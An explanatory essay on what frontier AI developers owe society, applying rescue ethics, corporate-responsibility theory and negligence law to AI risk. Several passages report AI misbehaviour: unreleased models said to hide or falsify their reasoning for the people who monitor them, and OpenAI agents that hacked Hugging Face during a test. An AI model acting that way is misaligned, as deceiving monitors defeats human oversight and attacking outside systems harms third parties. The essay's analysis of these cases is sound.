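# What the developers of the most capable AI systems owe to society, and whether inevitability lessens it

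## Who the developers are and what it means to owe a duty

A frontier developer is a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. It trains a model, a very large program that learns its abilities from data and trial and error, and then decides whether to keep the model in-house, sell access to it or publish it. Some people who do this work say it could end in catastrophe. The moral dispute is over whether these companies have duties to society that other people and firms lack, and whether those duties shrink if somebody else would build the technology anyway.

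### The companies at the frontier

At the end of 2026 three American companies lead the field: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. All three released new flagship models in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, three of Google's Gemini 4 models to between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to 17 November. The Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max around the same time. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, puts Meta, the owner of Facebook, alongside the three leaders and counts 44 models from the four companies so far this year. No single ranking settles which companies belong in the leading group. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*, called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but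 kept using an older Claude for most purposes.

Anyone who pays can use most of these models, but outsiders do not know what comes next. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who say that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to these sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people who monitor them. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their claims. There is some public evidence of the unreleased models, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can examine the proof but not the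 model.

Developers also control release. The November flagships all have closed weights, so customers send requests over the internet and never hold the numbers that make up the model. The developer can therefore restrict or retire a model. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic reserves it mainly for organisations that pass the company's verification programmes.

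Developers also decide when to train and use their models. The Argentine newspaper La Nación reported in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had forced the postponement. Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the next one's capabilities. A model that is held back can still be dangerous because the company's own staff and systems use it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

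### What their own people say about the danger

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic; alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, Hubinger wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this within the next decade at over 10%. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, also quotes him saying that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans.

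This is one man's judgment. Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'*, reports that Anthropic has not adopted the figure and that Hubinger later called the risk from today's models low. Nobody can check the estimate against past cases, because there are none. It also covers AI from every developer, so it does not measure how much of the risk Anthropic adds. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the remaining one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies would mean an expected toll of about eight million people.

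Others in the industry have expressed views like Hubinger's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment "calls for extreme caution" because an AI could become very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, even if it didn't match them at everything. CBS News reports that more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, and calls for slower gains in capability.

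Amodei is more hopeful than Hubinger sounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the view that this chance is fixed, as in a roll of the dice. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it possible to build AI safely, "we would stop".

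When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong, so the length of the list proves little. But few companies give prospective shareholders warnings like these about their own line of business. Mint, in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, quotes one that such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

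These warnings invite suspicion because saying that a product might overpower humanity also promotes it as powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares on talk of a $30 trillion market. That is a good reason not to let Amodei set the terms of regulation alone, but a weaker reason to dismiss Hubinger, since "we have no plan yet" does little to promote a product. The statements matter morally even if the estimates are wrong, because people who have publicly described a danger cannot later say they had no way of foreseeing it.

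### The view that AI is a normal technology

Many informed people expect less dramatic change. One is the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the paper *AI as Normal Technology*. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who worries about sudden and catastrophic change, he argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. To book travel or run a department, a system must learn much of the job inside real organisations, where mistakes cost money and people do not like being experimented on. Whatever happens inside the AI companies, he expects the effects elsewhere to arrive gradually, over decades. He compares AI to the internet, which became essential to every company without being a catastrophe that people had to survive.

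Narayanan accepts that there is some risk. He thinks the world is badly prepared for pandemics, with or without AI, and wants people to assume that any model can escape and copy itself. He would build defences that grow with the threat instead of relying on barriers that fail all at once. Cotra replies that he is wrong to focus on the slowest adopters, because a catastrophe could start in just one place, even if AI takes decades to reach the last cautious hospital. She fears it will start inside an AI company, where AI systems work mainly on building better ones and the public sees little until late.

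Narayanan said he would change his mind if evidence showed that cyberattackers gain on defenders as AI improves, or if AI companies handed broad decisions to their own systems. There has since been news on both. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own, and Anthropic has told investors that it relies on its own models to help produce future ones. Neither settles the matter, because one break-in does not show whether attackers are gaining on defenders, and using a model for research falls short of deferring to it. But both are reasons to hold Narayanan's view less firmly than in 2025.

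Much of the case for developers' duties holds however this dispute is resolved. A firm that sells ladders must take care that they do not collapse, and a firm that sells AI has the same duty even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Higher stakes only increase the amount of care it owes. A debt to the writers and programmers whose work went into training the models would depend on what the companies took and gained, not on how dangerous AI is. Duties that come with power depend partly on the stakes, because a company with a normal but hugely popular product still has power over its users, but less than it would if the stakes were high. The claims that depend most on high stakes are that developers hold humanity's future in trust, and that they must slow down or stop even if doing so would ruin them. Both claims are much weaker if Narayanan is right.

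### One accident, several duties

A driver on a harbour road glances at her phone, swerves and knocks a cyclist into the water. A passer-by is standing on the quay next to the only lifebelt. A lifeguard is on duty at the beach alongside.

All of them have general duties, which everyone owes to everyone. The driver broke one by driving carelessly, and the passer-by has one to help a drowning man when he can do so with little risk or effort. Special duties fall on some agents because of what they did, their role or their position. Because of what she did, the driver must now stop, call for help and pay for the damage, even if another motorist could do it equally well. The lifeguard did nothing to the cyclist, but his role requires him to swim out, at a risk that nobody could demand of a stranger. The passer-by is a less clear case, because he has no role and has done no harm. But he is the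 one standing beside the lifebelt, and that seems to turn a vague duty to help into a definite duty to throw it.

"Responsible" has two senses here. Someone has forward-looking responsibility when they must see that something is done or prevented, as the lifeguard must get the cyclist out of the water. The driver also has backward-looking responsibility, because she is open to blame for what has already happened and bound to repair it. A person can have the first kind without the second. If the lifeguard brings the cyclist in alive, he has discharged his responsibility and nobody blames him. When people say that AI companies "must take responsibility", they often shift between the two senses, and a company can accept that it must prevent future disasters while denying all blame for past harm.

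Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, draw finer distinctions, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. They distinguish being a cause of an event, having duties that attach to a role, being liable to legal sanction, and being morally responsible. They count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The driver's glance, the wet road and the cyclist's position were together enough to produce the accident, but the road and the cyclist's position would not have been enough without the glance, so the glance was a cause. The wet road was also a cause, but it is not morally responsible. Porter and colleagues hold that companies can have moral duties, through the people who compose them, but that AI systems cannot, because they cannot choose to act otherwise.

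Legal and moral duties also differ. French law can punish the passer-by for walking on, while English law generally lets a stranger do so, but his moral duty is the same in both countries. A legal duty may be a duty of care, which requires the precautions a reasonable person would take in the same work, or it may be absolute and bind whatever the burden. As an example from AI, Porter and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires producers of high-risk systems to assess them before deployment. They say it is often unclear how far developers' moral duties extend beyond such rules. Obeying every law therefore does not show that a company has met its moral duties.

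### Justification, excuse and reduced duty

In another version of the story, the driver was not looking at her phone, but swerved to save a child who had run into the road and would otherwise have died. If swerving was right, she has a justification, because she did what she ought to have done. But the cyclist still ended up in the harbour, and she may still owe him help.

Or suppose that her passenger was choking, and she panicked and drove far too fast when she should have pulled over. Most people would say that she acted wrongly but would blame her less for it. Her panic is an excuse, but she still owes an apology and the cost of the repairs.

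The lifeguard has a broken wrist and cannot swim out, so he has no duty to. He still has to shout for the rescue boat and do whatever else he can from the shore. If he does that, he needs neither a justification nor an excuse, because his duty was smaller than usual and he has met it. Porter and colleagues include the same idea in their tests for a fair role, which require that the task be practically achievable for the person who bears it.

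The inevitability objection is that advanced AI is coming whatever a particular developer does. People can mean this in three ways, and often do not say which. As a justification, it means that building is right because others will build anyway and a careful developer makes the result better. Amodei argues along these lines when he writes that, with many actors able to build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. As an excuse, it means that building is wrong but developers are acting under the pressure of the race. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) describes an industry in which nobody believes they can stop alone, because stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. As a claim of reduced duty, it means that one company cannot prevent advanced AI and so has no duty to prevent it.

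Each version of the inevitability argument needs its own proof. A developer that offers it as a justification has to show that the world is better off with that developer in the race. A developer that offers it as an excuse has to show that the pressure is so severe that decent people would give way to it. A developer that claims a reduced duty has to show that it cannot change the outcome, and even then it still owes whatever help it can give. The versions are also hard to combine. A company that claims to have made the whole industry safer cannot easily add that its choices make no difference, unless it means that it can change how AI arrives but not whether it does.

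The objection from inevitability can weaken a special duty only if developers have one, and there are four proposed grounds for thinking they do. The first is power, because a frontier developer can do things for the safety of others that almost nobody else can. The second is the imposition of risk, because it exposes people to a danger they did not choose. The third is stewardship, because it has taken on the role of looking after something of value on humanity's behalf. The fourth is debt, because it has profited from other people's work and owes them a share in return.

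## Whether power brings responsibility with it

The passer-by on the quay had to throw the lifebelt only because he was standing beside it. Frontier developers may be in a similar position on a much larger scale. They can do a great deal to protect people from dangerous AI and the people at risk can do very little, so perhaps that alone gives the developers a special duty. In premises, the argument is:

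1. An agent can greatly affect the vital interests of other people.
2. Those people cannot protect themselves.
3. Few or no other agents could protect them as well.
4. Anyone in that position has a special duty to act for the people who depend on them.
5. So this agent has that duty.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a situation, and premise 4 derives a duty from it. The argument concerns power to protect as well as power to harm. The general duty not to endanger others carelessly already applies to a developer who could release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Premise 4 adds a duty to protect people, sometimes from dangers that somebody else created, and most of the disagreement is about this added duty.

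### Four versions of the argument

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the most ambitious version of the argument that power brings responsibility. In his essay *Technology and Responsibility* he observed that earlier ethics assumed human action had a narrow reach, and so limited responsibility to match. People owed duties to their neighbours because those were the people they could affect. Modern technology can affect the whole living world and people not yet born, so Jonas extended responsibility to them. He also thought that anyone who acts on that scale has a duty to find out what their actions will do.

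Jonas's book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, takes the parent and the statesman as its models. Jonas holds that parents must care for a newborn simply because it will die if they don't, even though it has made no agreement with them and can offer them nothing in return. A statesman, unlike a parent, has usually sought his position, but he too must care for the people who depend on him, and for their future as well as their present. Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, calls this a reversal of the older idea of responsibility, in which subjects had to justify themselves to God, the sovereign or the law. Jonas instead requires the powerful to justify themselves to the vulnerable.

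From this Jonas drew the rule that nobody may ever put the existence of human life at stake, as Julian Young summarises it in *Hans Jonas*. Jonas also wanted the gloomier forecast to count for more when experts disagree about a technology with such stakes. If the chance that AI kills everyone is anywhere near Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, Jonas's rule forbids building the systems that carry that risk.

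Jonas's rule cannot settle the choice when every option carries some risk to humanity. If advanced AI could prevent a pandemic that might otherwise kill everyone, holding it back would be a gamble too. Taken literally, "never" also rules out a one-in-a-trillion chance. Jonas did allow a statesman to gamble a nation's existence to save it from destruction, but not merely to improve it. That distinction seems worth keeping even if the absolute rule is not. A developer that takes grave risks for faster economic growth has a much weaker justification than one that takes them to avert a greater disaster, provided the disaster is real.

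In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the special duties of parents, doctors, friends and business partners come from one person's vulnerability to another's choices, rather than from promise or consent, as is usually thought. On his principle, if A's interests are vulnerable to B's actions and choices, B has a special responsibility to protect them, and its strength depends on how much B can affect them. In this sense, a person is always vulnerable to someone in particular. A user who confides in a chatbot, for example, is vulnerable to the company that stores the conversation, and hardly at all to its rivals.

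As it stands, Goodin's principle covers too much. A man may stake his happiness on marrying a particular woman, but she does not owe him marriage. Premise 1 avoids that result if "vital interests" means things like life, health and basic liberty, to which people have some claim. The narrower principle still covers a developer whose model could help someone start an epidemic.

Keith Davis, an American management scholar, applied the idea to business in 1960. He argued that businessmen's social responsibilities should match their social power, and that those who avoided the responsibilities would gradually lose the power. He called this the iron law of responsibility. *The Law of Long-Run Self-Interest, or the Iron Law of Responsibility*, a University of Pittsburgh teaching page, gives a 1971 wording by Davis and Robert Blomstrom, in which society judges whether power is used responsibly. Garriga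 and Melé, in *Corporate Social Responsibility Theories*, describe a group of theories about companies' power in society and its responsible use.

The iron law is mainly a prediction, and a firm that behaved badly for decades without losing anything would still be doing wrong. The prediction also depends on society staying strong enough to take power away from those who misuse it, which is a risky assumption for a technology whose own makers worry about losing control of it.

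Iris Marion Young (2006), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, used sweatshops as an example of harm that no single agent causes. A factory owner who pays badly can say, with some truth, that competitors will undercut him if he pays more. Young blamed people who break labour law or abuse workers, but thought blame was a poor guide to what everyone else should do. She argued that everyone who takes part in the process shares a forward-looking responsibility to join with others to change it. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes this as a political responsibility, which falls even on shoppers who do nothing morally wrong by buying the clothes.

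Since nobody can work on every injustice, Young gave four parameters for deciding how much each agent should do:

- **Power** is the agent's capacity to influence the process that produces the injustice.
- **Privilege** is how much the agent gains from that process, since those who gain most can usually change their ways without serious hardship.
- **Interest** is the agent's stake in seeing the process change. The victims have the largest, so they share the responsibility too.
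- **Collective ability** is how easily the agent can act with others through organisations that already exist.

Frontier developers have great power and privilege, and there are few enough of them to meet in one room. Their interests are mixed because they profit from the race but would also suffer in any catastrophe. Young's account fits the AI race well, since developers make much the same excuse as her factory owner. It is also less demanding than Jonas's. On Young's account, a developer should work with others to change the race, and users, investors and governments bear some responsibility too.

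### Swimmers and boats

A child is drowning off a beach where only one adult can swim well. Premises 1 to 3 all hold, and almost everyone would agree that she must go in, unless the sea is so rough that she would probably drown too. She has this duty even though she never chose to be the only strong swimmer there. She would not have it if she could not swim, so her ability is part of what creates the duty.

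Suppose there are ten equally strong swimmers on the beach. Premise 3 is now false of each of them, because the other nine would do just as well. They still share a duty, and each must make sure that somebody goes, since it would be absurd if all ten were free to sit and watch. If one is already halfway to the child, the others can stay on the beach, but if all ten hesitate, none of them can use the other nine as an excuse.

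Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, discusses a case in which the patrons of a bar watch a rape and do nothing. Wood says each patron had a duty to try to get the others to act, even if none could have stopped the rape alone. Goodin similarly held that members of a group must organise protection if they can provide it only together. So an agent that is neither unique nor strong enough to succeed alone can still have a duty to help bring about joint action.

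In another version, the child is too far out for any swimmer, and one man has bought all the boats on the beach to rent to tourists. He must row out. He has less right than the lone swimmer to complain about the trouble, because before he bought the boats, a dozen other people could have rowed out. His duty comes partly from his power and partly from what he did to get it. Unlike the swimmer, he can also hand the oars to someone else.

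A frontier developer resembles all of these people, depending on the task. With its own unreleased model, it is like the lone swimmer, because nobody else can test the model, hold it back or tell the public what it does. The anonymous insiders Mills interviewed described internal models that sometimes hide their reasoning, and outsiders had no way to discover this.

Each developer shares control over the pace of the whole industry with several others. The blog post *Universal Moral Core Principle 2* complains that leaders of AI companies routinely say they would like to slow down, but that doing so would leave the field to somebody worse. Their defenders call them mere players in a game. The post replies that competition limits these leaders' power without removing it, because so few people influence the outcome. That seems right. Even if no company can slow the industry alone, each can propose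 terms on which it would slow down, and it doesn't need the others' agreement to propose them.

Like the boat owner, developers sought the power they now have, in their case by raising money, buying chips and hiring researchers. Sharma and Monalisa, in a 2026 column for the Indian Express, point out that universities helped create the foundations of modern AI, while access to the best models, computing power and important data increasingly depends on private companies. The comparison is inexact because developers built most of what they control, while the boats were already on the beach, and because governments can still pass laws. But if a public body cannot check a model because the necessary staff and machines are inside the companies, the companies cannot treat that body's weakness as an accident. A developer may also be adding to the danger, unlike anyone on the beach, and this gives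 it further duties that do not depend on its power to help.

### Ruggie and Wood on companies that could help

Rescue cases involve individuals, and people disagree about how far a company's power to help gives it a duty to do so. John Ruggie, then the United Nations special representative on business and human rights, left open whether companies must help people in distress, but he denied that a company is responsible for what others do just because it has influence over them. In *Clarifying the Concepts of “Sphere of influence” and “Complicity”* (2008), he separated two meanings of influence. A company has impact when its activities or relationships cause harm, and it has leverage when it could sway someone else who is causing harm or who could prevent it. Ruggie held companies responsible for their impact, but for leverage only in particular circumstances.

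Ruggie argued that holding a company responsible merely because it has leverage assumes that "can implies ought". The familiar principle is the reverse, that if someone ought to do something, they must be able to do it. His researchers, Lehr and Jenkins (2007), had already written in *Business and human rights* that influence alone cannot be the basis for assigning responsibility. Ruggie thought that basing responsibility on leverage would make companies answerable for harms in which they had no part. It would also invite manipulation, since a government could neglect its own duties in the hope that public pressure would make a rich company perform them. In a later report he added that a large company in a small, poor country could end up doing much of the governing without any democratic legitimacy.

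The worry about manipulation also applies to AI. A legislature that expects developers to restrain themselves has less reason to pass a law, and developers can cite their voluntary rules as proof that no law is needed. This is a reason to keep the state's duties separate from the companies', but it does not show that the companies have none. Wood makes the same reply about human rights, arguing that a company's efforts do not excuse a government's failure.

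Wood also accepts a good deal of Ruggie's case. A prosperous Canadian company with no ties to Cambodia does not owe help to Cambodian children just because it can afford to give it. He agrees with the philosopher Tom Sorell that a company which loses its money and power keeps its obligations, though it may become less able to meet them. But Wood thinks that leverage can create a duty when four conditions hold:

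- The company has a morally significant connection to the victim or the wrongdoer, or the harm has a close connection to its products or activities.
- It can make an appreciable contribution to improving matters, alone or with others.
- It can do so at modest cost, given its resources and the strength of the connection.
- The threat to human rights is substantial.

The connection matters because a duty that could fall on anyone in the world has to be narrow. A stranger owes help only in an emergency, and only when helping requires little sacrifice. A surgeon need not take a train from Calcutta to Meerut to save someone who is not his patient, even if that person will otherwise die. A company with a real connection owes help in less extreme cases and must accept somewhat more sacrifice. In one of Wood's examples, a company whose glue people sniff to get high has a stronger duty to do something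 about it than a company that makes no such product.

The United Nations later moved partway towards Wood's position. The Guiding Principles that Ruggie submitted in 2011 require a company to try to prevent harm by its business partners when that harm is directly linked to what the company does or sells, even if the company played no part in it. Wood welcomed this but thought the "direct link" requirement was vague and possibly too narrow.

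For AI, the difference matters mostly in how a company deals with other developers. Ruggie and Wood would both hold a company responsible for harm that its own models cause. But suppose a rival is about to release a dangerous model, and the company knows how to make it safer. On Ruggie's 2008 view, the company has no responsibility to help, because it has not contributed to the danger. Wood would ask about the connection, which is fairly strong because the rival's model belongs to the same industry and may use the same methods. Sharing a safety technique or warning a regulator would also usually cost little compared with what a leading developer earns. Wood's conditions therefore seem to create a duty to act.

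Relying too heavily on that duty would be a mistake, because its terms are vague. Wood replies that companies already cope with words like "significant" and "modest" when they disclose their finances or face claims for negligence. That is true, but people dispute how large the threat from AI is, and a company that would lose money by acting has a motive to judge the threat small.

Wood also limits the duty based on leverage to what a company can do at modest cost, so the duty can never put a company out of business. But he thinks that if a company itself causes or contributes to harm and can avoid doing so only by closing down, it must close down, because a company, unlike a person, has no right to life. Showing that a developer is powerful is therefore not enough to show that it must stop even if stopping would ruin it.

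### Friedman's objection

The economist Milton Friedman thought that social responsibility was not a manager's job. His 1970 New York Times essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, treats a manager as an employee of the shareholders. If he spends the company's money on social goals that neither the law nor profit requires, he is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or staff. In effect he is taxing them and deciding how to use the proceeds. Friedman thought that both were jobs for an elected government. Nobody elected the manager, and knowing how to run a company does not make him an expert on social problems.

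American law has often favoured a similar view. *Social Irresponsibility in Management* quotes one account of the law, in which directors owe stockholders, and nobody else, a "single-minded duty of unswerving loyalty".

Friedman's argument is weaker against a duty to avoid harm than against a duty to do good. He required managers to obey the law and ethical custom, and ethical custom forbids endangering people for money. If it would be wrong for shareholders to expose a city to poison to get richer, it is also wrong for a manager to do it on their behalf, because they cannot give him permission they do not have.

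Friedman's point about mandates also applies to building AI. A chief executive who decides how much danger the public will bear for the sake of a product is making a public decision that nobody elected him to make. If the lack of a mandate is a reason not to spend shareholders' money on the poor, it should also be a reason not to risk strangers' lives. Friedman could answer that the government should set the limits and companies should compete within them. That works where the government knows enough to set limits, but less well when the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company.

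Some of these companies have also told investors not to expect them to put profit above everything else. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Their investors therefore have little basis for complaining that caution misuses their money. This reply does not apply to Google's parent, Alphabet, which is an ordinary corporation.

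*Universal Moral Core Principle 2* blames Friedman's essay for encouraging a narrow view of responsibility, and argues that he saw only markets and elections as legitimate limits on power. This is a little unfair, because Friedman also wrote about ethical custom, though he gave it a very small role.

Friedman's argument is stronger when companies take up large social projects. A developer has no mandate to decide which jobs should survive, or how a country should share its wealth, merely because it has the money and machines to try. The management scholars Lee Preston and James Post proposed a limit that seems about right for duties based on power. They thought managers should carry out the company's basic work and deal with its unintended effects, such as pollution, but go no further. On that view, making a model safe and warning people about its dangers are part of a developer's job, but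 planning the future economy is not.

### A duty to protect is not a right to rule

Jonas's comparison with parents is awkward because parents decide for an infant, who cannot decide for itself. If developers stand in the same relation to the public, they may decide for everyone else, and the more powerful they become, the more they may decide. Sharma and Monalisa ask who should judge that a capability is too dangerous to release, who can require a pause, and why the answer should depend mainly on companies that gain by moving first. Jonas's argument makes the powerful answerable to the vulnerable, so it should not be used to make developers the judges of these questions.

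A duty to protect people does not bring authority over them. A swimmer may drag a drowning child ashore, but that does not entitle her to set the rules for the beach. Rescue also differs from most decisions about AI. It is over quickly, there is no time to consult anyone, and nobody doubts that the child wants to live. People disagree about how fast AI should develop and how much danger its benefits are worth, and developers can ask them.

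The public knows little about AI models partly because the companies that develop them keep their work secret. A developer therefore cannot justify deciding for the public by arguing that people know too little to choose well, especially about models they have never seen.

Goodin saw a related danger in dependence. He thought one party could exploit another when power between them was unequal, the weaker needed something the stronger supplied, the weaker could not get it elsewhere, and the stronger could withhold it at will. Removing any of these conditions makes exploitation harder. So the man with the boats should row out to the child today and afterwards make sure other people can reach a boat. For a developer, the equivalent is to let independent experts test its models, give regulators the information they need and accept laws it cannot waive. *Universal Moral Core Principle 2* similarly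 suggests that people who feel the weight of their power can seek advice or give up some of it.

Power alone can therefore support duties of restraint, warning and aid. A developer that could do great harm must find out what its models can do before it uses or sells them, and hold them back if it cannot tell. It must also warn people about dangers that only its own staff can see. This is probably the hardest duty to deny, since giving a warning usually requires little of the developer and nobody else can do it. And it must help others when this requires only a modest sacrifice, such as by sharing a safety method with a rival or working towards an agreement to slow down.

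Power cannot give a developer the right to decide how much danger other people must accept, even if the developer would choose more wisely than they would. The developer would need their consent, or permission from an institution with authority to act for them.

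## The duty of care towards people put at risk

The strong swimmer on the beach had a duty to save the child because she could, even though she had not put the child in danger. Frontier developers, by contrast, build the systems that may hurt people, so they have a duty of care towards the people they put at risk. They would have this duty even if they were too weak to rescue anybody, just as a laboratory with two employees and a freezer full of deadly virus does.

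This duty is also harder to escape. The swimmer can stay ashore if she would probably drown, or if somebody else is already halfway to the child. But a man who keeps dynamite in a block of flats must get rid of it if he can't afford to store it safely, even though the fire brigade knows more about explosions than he does.

Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. Building and using a frontier model exposes people to a foreseeable chance of serious harm.
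2. Most of those people have not agreed to bear that risk.
3. Anyone who exposes others to such a risk must take reasonable precautions against it, and must stop if no precaution would make the risk acceptable.
4. So a frontier developer must take those precautions or stop.

Premise 3 states a general duty of care, which cyclists and airlines both owe to strangers. But an airline has to do far more than a cyclist to meet it, and a frontier developer may have to do more than an airline. Anyone who creates a danger also has special duties to warn people and repair any damage, as the careless driver on the harbour road does.

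### How the law came to protect strangers

Until the twentieth century, English and American courts usually let people sue the maker of a faulty product only if they had bought it directly from the maker, with exceptions for things like poison. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown out of it when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. Buick argued that it owed care only to the dealer. Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, replied that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car. He held that if a product is dangerous when carelessly made, and its maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again, the maker owes them care whether or not they have a contract. Cardozo thought Buick should have inspected the wheel, even though it came from a reputable firm.

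The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached a similar result in *M'Alister (or Donoghue) v Stevenson* (1932). A woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the bottle, so she had no contract to sue on. Lord Atkin held that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, and that a neighbour is anyone so closely and directly affected by an act that the person doing it ought to have them in mind. Atkin said that Cardozo had stated the law as he himself would wish to state it.

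Lord Buckmaster dissented because he could not see where such a duty would end. He quoted an earlier judge's warning that if the courts went one step beyond the contract, there was "no reason why we should not go fifty". AI makes this worry more serious, because a model that helped someone start an epidemic could harm people who had never heard of its developer. Cardozo also said that the danger must be probable, and that a remote relationship between the parties might defeat a claim. A court could therefore doubt that a developer owes a legal duty to everyone on earth. The moral duty is less doubtful, because a company that might poison a reservoir doesn't owe less care when the reservoir serves more people.

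The duty also covers dangers that a developer should have noticed but didn't. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) imagine a man who throws a rock at someone's head and refuses to think about what will happen. He is responsible for the injury because he could have foreseen it. They argue that AI developers are likewise responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses of their systems, including military uses they never intended. Developers may be relieved of this responsibility if they take steps to make those uses less likely.

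### The four elements of negligence

Negligence is the legal wrong of breaching a duty of care and thereby causing damage. FindLaw's *What Are the Elements of Negligence?* lists four things that an injured person has to prove:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the injured person care.
- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
- **Causation:** the breach led to the injury.
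- **Damage:** the injured person suffered a loss for which the law gives compensation.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how the duty of care might apply to a developer. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out computer attacks. Agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the break-in.

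The general danger was foreseeable. OpenAI had been treating some of its models as a high cybersecurity risk since February. In June, Amodei had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models posed "very real risks to cybersecurity". OpenAI may not have expected these agents to attack this company, but anyone testing a system that is good at breaking into computers can foresee that it might break into the wrong ones. The agents harmed an outside company during a test, so a developer's duty of care must begin before it releases a model.

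Breach is harder to establish, because even a careful company can have an accident. Whether OpenAI was negligent depends on what it did to contain the agents and how burdensome better containment would have been. A developer that runs a similar test today knows about the break-in and has less excuse if another one happens.

Causation becomes harder to prove when somebody misuses a model. A developer may argue that a user who bypassed its safeguards broke the causal chain between the developer's conduct and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow this defence only when the bypass was sophisticated, since otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and blame anyone who got past them. Nuclear operators are already subject to a similar rule. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that they remain liable for harm by third parties if their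 own security was inadequate.

Law and morality differ most over the requirement of damage. A company that gambles recklessly with people's lives and gets lucky has usually injured nobody, so nobody can claim compensation from it, but it still did wrong by taking the gamble.

### Learned Hand's test

Courts also need a way to decide how much care is reasonable, and the American judge Learned Hand offered one in a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* was moored in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. The barge broke loose after a tug's crew adjusted its ropes, and it drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank.

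Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, held the barge's owner partly at fault for leaving her unattended during working hours. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is negligent if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L.

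The burden of a precaution can include more than money. Hand wrote that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and so counted the attendant's loss of freedom to go ashore as part of the burden.

Hand's test helps to explain why Buick lost. Its supplier had delivered 80,000 wheels, and none had proved to be made of defective wood, so any one wheel was very unlikely to fail. But a failure could kill someone, and an inspection was simple. The same reasoning applies to AI disasters that are unlikely but enormous. Hand's test can justify great expense to guard against a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disaster, even though that chance might not count under Cardozo's requirement that a danger be probable.

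Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one in a thousand (these figures are invented for illustration). For a single measure, P is the amount by which it lowers the chance of harm, so here P is 0.001.

- The measure prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion.
- It costs $2 billion, which is less than $5 billion, so Hand's test requires it.
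- The developer has $1 trillion in assets and cannot pay more than that in damages.
- The measure therefore saves the developer only 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion in expected liability.

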